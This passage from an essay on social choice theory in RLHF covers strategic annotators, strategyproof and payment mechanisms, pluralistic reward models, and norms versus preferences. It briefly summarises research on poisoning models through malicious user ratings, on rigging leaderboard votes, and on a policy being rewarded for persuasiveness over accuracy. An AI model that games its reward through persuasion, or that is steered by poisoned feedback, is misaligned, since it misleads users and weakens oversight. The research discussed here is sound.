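The lie gets the 55 their favourite answer if at least 36 of them take part. It can backfire if the other 45 expect it. The 45 like blunt advice least, so they would rather have a refusal (C), and they can get one by falsely ranking C first. If all 55 lie, C wins as long as at least 11 of the 45 do this. Everyone then gets an answer they like less than B, which would have won if everyone had reported honestly.

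Annotators can gain from smaller lies too, because the policy depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose 30 people lie and the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy gives blunt advice about 34 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent, although B still ranks first. With β at 1, the same lie raises blunt advice only from 33 to 37 per cent, and refusals rise from 12 to 23 per cent.

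### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Switching to another voting rule doesn't remove the problem. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a counterpart to Arrow's theorem. It covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, accepts every possible ranking, and allows at least three options to win. Under any such rule, either one person always dictates the winner or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

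The theorem doesn't show how often those situations arise, or whether people know enough about one another's preferences to exploit them. It also doesn't apply when there are only two options, where a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie.

Lotteries help only a little. Gibbard later showed that a lottery over three or more options is immune to lying only if it amounts to picking at random either one annotator who decides alone or a vote between two fixed options. Following a randomly chosen annotator meets this condition, but a maximal lottery doesn't. In the earlier cycle of 100 annotators, the maximal lottery gives A and B 40 per cent each and C 20 per cent. If nine of the 30 people who like A best falsely put B first, A and B get about 49 per cent each and C gets 2 per cent. The lie makes their favourite answer more likely and nearly eliminates the one they like least.

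### Strategic labellers in RLHF

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analysed this problem for methods that learn a separate reward for each labeller. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. In their model, each labeller's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. A strategic labeller picks false weights and then judges every pair of answers as someone with those weights would.

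For example, suppose Ann values only frankness and Bob values only warmth. One answer scores 0.5 on both features, and another scores 0.75 on frankness and 0 on warmth. A utilitarian developer picks the balanced answer, because its total utility is 1 and the other's is 0.75. But if Ann labels as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes frankness, the balanced answer appears to give her no utility. Its apparent total falls to 0.5, so the developer picks the frank answer. Ann's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Bob's falls from 0.5 to 0.

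Ann can also gain from the same lie under MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model for whoever seems worst off. If Bob gives each feature a weight of 0.5, honest labels again lead to the balanced answer. Ann's false labels make her seem worst served by that answer, so the algorithm picks the frank answer instead.

In the worst case, one strategic labeller can ruin the result for everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which many labellers have mild preferences and one pretends to care intensely about a feature that nobody values. If the method adds up everyone's estimated utilities, that labeller's exaggerated utility can outweigh all the others. A labeller can exaggerate simply by choosing the same way every time, because under the Bradley-Terry model, consistent choices imply strong preferences. Ordinary RLHF is less vulnerable because it pools the labels and counts each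 one equally.

### The price of preventing it

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, with *k* labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable average utility, even with unlimited data. For 100 labellers, the guarantee is at most 1 per cent.

In the proof, each labeller has a different favourite answer worth 1, all of them share a second choice worth almost 1, and every other answer is worth almost nothing to them. Choosing the shared second choice would give everyone nearly full utility. But the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one labeller or choose between two fixed answers. Following one labeller benefits only that person, even if the labeller is picked by lottery, and the two fixed answers may be nearly worthless to everyone.

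This is a worst case, and it rules out only methods that are perfectly strategyproof in every situation. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore proposed one that is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions:

1. Fit each labeller's weights separately, with a range of weights that would also fit their labels.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights, and repeat this for every combination of weights within those ranges.
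3. Choose the policy whose welfare is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five people's weights on warmth are −1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the last person can claim a weight of 100 without moving the median from 0.3. They could move it only by claiming a weight below 0.3, which would push the median further from the 0.6 they want.

The remaining gain from lying is, with high probability, at most proportional to

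$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons from each person, *d* is the number of features, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and κ<sub>i</sub> is larger when person *i*'s comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. Halving this limit takes about four times as many comparisons from each person.

The main assumption is that a policy can adjust every feature independently, so that making an answer warmer never makes it less frank. This removes the trade-off in Ann and Bob's case and the conflict behind the 1/*k* result. When the assumption holds and the weights are known, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether each feature should be as high or as low as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that the method approaches the highest average utility as more labellers join and each provides more data, but their proof treats the median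 as converging to the average. It may not converge when preferences are lopsided, and the Sign Estimator has the same weakness.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if labels contain no noise and training and use involve the same mix of choices. This is consistent with the Borda example because their model always chooses between two answers and, in effect, picks each in proportion to the labels. Falsely choosing C over B only makes the model pick C over B more often, which hurts the annotator who lied. When a policy can choose among three answers and β is small, the same false label helps A. Training that strongly favours the top-scoring answer therefore gives annotators more reason to lie.

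### Charging groups for their influence

Economists often use payments to deal with misreporting. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, that share the cost of fine-tuning one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the developer maximises the groups' total utility minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

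Sun and colleagues proved that, without payments, a group can gain by understating how much it values its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. This holds whenever that answer has some value to the group and the group isn't indifferent between all the answers.

Their remedy adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each participant for the loss it causes the others. Let W<sub>−i</sub> be the total utility of every group except *i*, minus the training penalty. Group *i* pays

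$$p_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with everyone})$$

Ignoring the training penalty, suppose 55 people value blunt advice at 1 and gentle advice at 0.4, while the other 45 value them at 0.2 and 0.8. Blunt advice wins with a total value of 64 to 58. The smaller group gets 9 from it but would have got 36 from gentle advice, so the larger group pays the difference of 27. The smaller group pays nothing, because its presence didn't change the result. If it claimed to have 60 members, gentle advice would win and the group would get 36. But it would owe 33 for the larger group's loss, leaving it with 3, less than the 9 it gets by reporting honestly.

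The payments require an extra training run for each group, to find out what the model would have been without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Reusing models saved during the main run takes little extra compute but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Stopping the extra runs early keeps that guarantee but can produce negative payments. The method also needs an objective that adds up the groups' utilities, so it doesn't work with maximin or Nash welfare.

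They tested it using Llama-2 7B, with reward models standing in for two groups that wanted, for example, harmless or humorous answers. A group that overstated its size or its differences from the other group got a model that suited it better, but the payments more than cancelled the gain. The developers could choose only among blends of models trained on one reward each, and no people took part. The test therefore confirms that the payments work as calculated, but not that real organisations would report honestly in response.

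VCG payments suit clients who are buying a model together. Charging annotators would be odd because developers normally pay them, and charging the public for influence would favour wealthier people. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* also warns that participants can defeat VCG payments by colluding or using several identities.

### Paying for honest labels

Peer prediction is a way to pay people for their labels without knowing the right answer. Paying annotators to agree with one another would give those who expect to be in the minority a reason to copy the majority. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, Miller and colleagues instead proposed in 2005 to pay people according to how well their reports predict a random peer's report.

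Suppose people who prefer B expect half of their peers to prefer it too, while those who prefer A expect only 40 per cent to prefer B. The scheme converts each report into the matching forecast and pays the annotator according to the forecast's accuracy. Someone who prefers B expects to earn most by saying so, even if B is usually the less popular answer. This works only if people's own preferences are evidence about other people's. If everyone knows that the split is 55 to 45, both reports imply the same forecast and annotators earn nothing extra by being honest.

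Another weakness is that people can do well by all giving the same uninformative answer. Stanford's chapter describes a related problem in a class where students graded one another's work. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave everybody 80 per cent could get 96 per cent for accuracy.

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed payments for pairwise comparisons and named RLHF as a use. Each person judges only one pair. No one gains by lying if everyone else is honest, and honesty pays more than any other stable strategy that everyone shares. The proof assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as either of those. The running example breaks this assumption, because B beats C every time while A beats C only 55 per cent of the time. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to rewarding careful work on questions with a shared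 answer than to collecting opinions on which people really disagree.

It also assumes that people mainly care about the payment. Someone who wants to change how a model discusses abortion may give up a few dollars to do so.

### Who has the motive and the power?

Paid contractors usually have little reason to misreport their preferences and little influence over the model, since each supplies a small share of the labels, on prompts that somebody else chose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that some are asked only to apply the designers' preferences to new cases. Those annotators aren't voting, and developers can check their labels against the instructions.

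Careless or unstable answers may be a bigger problem among contractors than strategic ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two RLHF datasets and found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Ordinary users are a more serious concern where developers train on their ratings, because they can choose their own prompts and may have something to promote. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed in laboratory tests on seven-billion-parameter models that one user's ratings could make a model repeat false claims to everyone. In one set of tests, malicious ratings made up a tenth of the 2,000 training examples, a much larger share than one person would normally have in a commercial system. However, the paper cites evidence that the number of malicious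 examples can matter more than their share.

Companies have a commercial motive to influence Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated from an offline simulation that about a thousand votes could change the rankings if the site had no defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) estimated that hundreds could be enough, using records of about 1.7 million votes from the site. The leaderboard's developers worked on the first study and added protections such as login requirements. Both studies concern rankings of finished models, but developers who train on open voting data would face similar risks. None of this work documents a real case of people misreporting preferences to steer a deployed model.

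Developers can give less weight to users who seem unreliable. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people answers from two models, one known to be better, and using their choices to estimate the quality of their labels. This should catch careless users, but a strategic user could answer honestly except on the topic they want to influence. The method could also discount people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style.

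Interest groups have a motive to misreport their preferences in public consultations and a realistic chance of success, since a few hundred organised people could dominate an exercise with a thousand participants. The scoring rule that Anthropic's researchers used with Polis might be especially vulnerable if anyone could join, because a bloc that voted alike and formed its own group could veto any statement. Recruiting participants by lottery makes this much harder, because an organisation whose members make up 5 per cent of the population would expect only about 50 of 1,000 places.

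A lottery does not protect against manipulation by the people who run the consultation. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that misreporting is only one kind of manipulation, and that designers can also decide whose views count, ask loaded questions, or pick a rule that favours the result they want. A developer could do all of these even if every annotator answered honestly.

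## Are combined preferences the right target for a single model?

Even if annotators answer honestly and developers combine their answers by a well-chosen rule, the result is usually one set of preferences for one model. Some researchers think this compromise is the wrong aim, because a developer could give different people different responses. Others think people's preferences are a poor guide to how a model should behave, however developers combine them.

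### Reward models that disagree as often as people do

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed training a small set of reward models that reproduces people's disagreements. A set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward models that prefer one answer matches the share of annotators who do. If the set has *k* reward models with weights α<sub>j</sub> that add up to 1, its share for *y* over *z* is

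$$\hat{p}(y \succ z) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y) > r_j(z)\big]$$

The calibration error is the average squared difference between this share and the annotators' share.

In the running example, two reward models are enough. One copies the ranking of the 55 annotators who prefer blunt advice, with a weight of 0.55, and the other copies that of the 45 who prefer gentle advice, with a weight of 0.45. Developers would train a separate policy on each. They could then show users both answers, merge the answers into one, pick the policy that suits the user, or pick one at random according to the weights. Picking at random gives blunt advice 55 per cent of the time, as following a random annotator would.

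This method requires only the share of annotators who prefer each answer in a pair, whereas methods that fit a reward model to each group also require identifying the annotators. But those shares aren't enough to recover anyone's full ranking, so a calibrated set of reward models can leave out some people's favourite answer. Suppose half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. A set of two reward models that rank them B, A, C and C, A, B is perfectly calibrated because it matches the even split on every pair, but neither model ranks A first.

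A calibrated set can be small even when the population is large. If developers could copy the preferences of *k* randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error on a pair that splits the population *p* to 1 − *p* would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, that would be at most 0.01, or a typical error of no more than about ten percentage points. In practice, nobody observes an annotator's full preferences, and Halpern and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for one prompt. They instead build the set one model at a time, training the first to predict the annotators' vote shares and each later one to correct the remaining errors.

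The researchers trained eight reward models from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets, three with human labels and one with scores from other models. On new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single reward model, and the gains levelled off at about six. This hypothetical single model was hard to beat in one respect, because it always gave the higher score to the answer most annotators preferred. But the comparison used only the order of its scores, so it counted as predicting 100 to 0 even when annotators split 55 to 45. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can do better than this because its predictions also use the difference between its scores.

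The researchers had each reward model rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed. They didn't train policies on these rewards. The result suggests that such policies would differ too, but doesn't show that users would be happier with them.

A calibrated set might also include a reward model that reflects extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove such models with a limited loss of calibration. But at the levels of disagreement in their datasets, and with a starting error of 0.01, the proof guarantees calibration no better than predicting an even split for every pair would give. They also say that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than reproducing the population's views.

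### A reward for each user

Personalisation goes further and gives each user their own reward. Few people supply enough comparisons to fit a whole reward model, so, as the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues explains, some methods fit components that everyone shares and estimate only how much each person values them:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{m} w_{u,m}\,r_m(x,y)$$

If one component scores frankness and another scores warmth, a few of a user's choices may be enough to estimate their weights *w* and decide whether to give them blunt or gentle advice.

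The survey warns that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Someone who wants to hear that a difficult colleague is entirely to blame will tend to choose answers that say so, and a model fitted to those choices will say it more often. This risk is one reason the 2025 paper uses only a few reward models, though neither work measures how large it is.

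Personalisation also leaves out people who are affected by an answer but don't see it. The colleague has a stake in whether the user confronts them, but supplied no labels. Sen's conflict between individual choice and unanimity can then return. Developers can set limits, such as refusing to help users harm others, but the same limits have to apply to everybody, so people who disagree about them again face a problem of collective choice.

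### Letting the user choose

A model could instead offer several answers and let the user pick. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, asked how well one model can serve a divided population in this way. They measure how often a random user finds at least one of the model's *k* answers as good as the single answer of any rival policy. The best rate that a method can guarantee is

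$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

which is 50 per cent for one answer, 75 per cent for three and 90 per cent for nine.

No method can promise more. If there are a very large number of possible answers and every ranking of them is equally common among users, then given any *k* answers and one rival, each of the k + 1 is equally likely to be a user's favourite among them. The rival therefore wins with probability 1/(k + 1).

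To reach this rate, Cai and Zheng use a game with *k* + 1 players. Each player submits one answer, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random user prefers their answer to all the others. At an equilibrium where everyone uses the same policy, each player wins equally often, so at most 1/(*k* + 1) of the time. No player can win more often by switching policies, so a rival policy beats *k* answers drawn from the equilibrium policy at most 1/(*k* + 1) of the time.

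When a user gets one answer, the NLHF policy achieves the best possible guarantee of 50 per cent, but giving more answers may not raise that guarantee. In the running example, NLHF without a KL penalty always gives blunt advice, so a user who asks for four answers gets blunt advice four times. If a policy gave blunt and gentle advice equally often, the four answers would include each user's favourite about 94 per cent of the time.

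This idea also comes from voting theory, where researchers had already studied committees chosen so that few voters prefer any outsider to every member. Cai and Zheng adapted those results to show that a suitable set of *k* answers exists. They needed the game to show that a model can produce such a set by sampling one answer at a time. Their guarantee assumes that users recognise their favourite answer, and it doesn't account for the effort of reading the others. It also measures only the user's satisfaction, and somebody who wants harmful help is more likely to find it among nine answers than in one.

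Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an economic argument for waiting until the time of use to apply preferences. His main results concern predictions about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is ill. Suppose a missed illness costs nine times as much as needless treatment. A doctor should then treat anyone whose probability of illness is above

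$$\tau = \frac{\text{cost of needless treatment}}{\text{cost of needless treatment} + \text{cost of a missed illness}} = \frac{1}{1+9} = 0.1$$

A doctor with different priorities can use the same predictions with another threshold.

Training a model on one doctor's priorities can discard information that a second doctor needs. Suppose half the patients have a 5 per cent chance of illness and half have a 30 per cent chance. If the model separates the two groups, the second doctor treats only the higher-risk patients, and the average loss is 0.575. If training has merged the groups into one score, that doctor treats everyone and the average loss rises to 0.825, because no later adjustment to the score can separate the groups again.

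Gans proves that training without preferences is at least as good as training with them for any user who maximises expected utility, provided that building preferences in reduces the model's incentive to learn finer distinctions. He notes that this condition can fail for some common training losses. He extends the argument to RLHF and finds that preference training helps when the objective is stable and matches what users want, but reduces flexibility when objectives differ or change. There is also an exception for users who struggle to turn detailed predictions into decisions, since preference training can do part of this for them. This exception probably covers a lot of ordinary chatbot use. Someone who asks for advice about a colleague may not want to compare several replies, and a model with no preference training may not give a usable one.

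### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) rejects preferences as the target. It argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are only evidence about values. When honesty and kindness conflict, someone may have no settled view of how much of one to give up for the other, but a single reward score requires a definite trade-off. The paper accepts such scores for narrow tasks like planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against comfort.

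They also argue that annotators' labels often aren't the kind of preferences welfare economics needs. An annotator who says which answer follows the instructions better is judging how good each answer is of its kind, not which would improve their own life. Harsanyi's theorem is most naturally about what is good for each person, so it gives little reason to add up such judgements. Even accurate reports of what people would enjoy can leave out something important. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright owners might reasonably claim a veto, however large the majority.

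Preferences also change as people adapt to what is available to them, including in oppressive or addictive surroundings. An assistant that tries to satisfy someone's current preferences over a long period may end up shaping those preferences, which don't themselves show which changes are acceptable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should recognise that it may not know what the user wants, help the user make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, and avoid harming other people. If asked about the difficult colleague, it might ask what happened and explain the likely effects of being blunt or gentle, instead of adopting the tone that most annotators liked. Developers could still train it on people's judgements, but as evidence of what the norms require.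 The researchers think RLHF already works partly like this, because annotators often apply criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They offer the proposal as a research agenda, not as a decisive case against preferences.

The norms would come from agreement among the people affected. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, had similarly argued that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, not to discover the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. For example, a user may have a claim to help, and a colleague may have a claim not to be harmed by it. They argue that telling a model to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved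 and lacks a proper public justification. On their account, the right principles are those that a fair process produces. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes this process as social deliberation, and adds that the principles may vary with local customs and the use of the system.

### Who chooses the norms?

People disagree about norms too, so defenders of social choice can reply that choosing norms also requires combining conflicting views. Halpern and colleagues make this point about constitutions in their 2026 survey, since a constitution combines people's views on which principles to include. Someone must then decide what to do when the principles conflict. In the running example, the 55 might vote for a rule that assistants should be frank and the 45 for a rule that they should be kind. If the developer adopts both rules, the model still has to choose how to answer.

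Choosing norms can still be easier than combining preferences about answers, because people can discuss a short list of norms and suggest new ones. Both groups might accept a rule that the assistant should ask users what kind of advice they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on how to compare everyone's preferences. The public constitution gives this some support, though only for principles that didn't divide the voters.

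When people can't agree, the same researchers suggest using norms that people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation, or letting groups run separate systems if those systems have little effect on anyone else. When the effects on others are large, they hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards. A hypothetical negotiation gives a great deal of power to whoever predicts its result, and separate systems don't help the colleague. People most need an actual procedure for deciding in these cases.

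The reply therefore shows that voting theory is still needed when the target is norms, but not that preferences are the right target. Critics can accept a vote on norms and still deny that maximizing total preference satisfaction is always best. They can also ask for a different procedure, such as one that gives people with strong claims a veto, and voting theorists can study its consequences.

Winning a vote may not be enough to justify a norm. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to justify a model's answers on matters of reasonable moral disagreement, because none gives enough reason to think the answers are correct or enough political legitimacy to impose them. Experts might know more, but whether they should decide is also disputed. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications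 for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, contrast deferring to experts on norms with letting the affected people choose. Holding a vote can't settle that dispute, because someone must first decide who can vote.

### When the judgements themselves are wrong

Every method that learns from people's judgements depends on how good those judgements are. Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that if independent annotators are each more often wrong than right, a larger majority vote is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a wrong answer sounds more convincing than the right one, and each annotator independently picks the right one only 40 per cent of the time. A majority of 101 annotators will then pick the right one only about 2 per cent of the time. If every annotator prefers the wrong answer, even the unanimity condition requires the reward model to score it higher.

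Annotators may prefer the worse answer because the subject is beyond their competence, as when they judge a long proof or a piece of code with a subtle security flaw. Training can also cause this, because a policy earns reward for answers that annotators approve of and so can gain by becoming more persuasive as well as more accurate. Changing from Borda's rule to a maximal lottery doesn't remove that incentive, because both reward an answer for winning comparisons.

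Most annotators sometimes share the same error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of people who don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes. If 90 of 100 annotators miss the trope in a joke and prefer the joke to a duller answer, Borda's, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules all rank the joke first. The researchers suggest choosing annotators from the people whom an answer might harm, since they often know more about the harm. They also consider giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That would block the joke, but it would also let one mistaken annotator block accurate medical advice. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs evidence beyond the votes about who is right.

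Replacing preferences with norms does not remove this difficulty, because annotators who apply a norm of honesty still have to know whether an answer is true.
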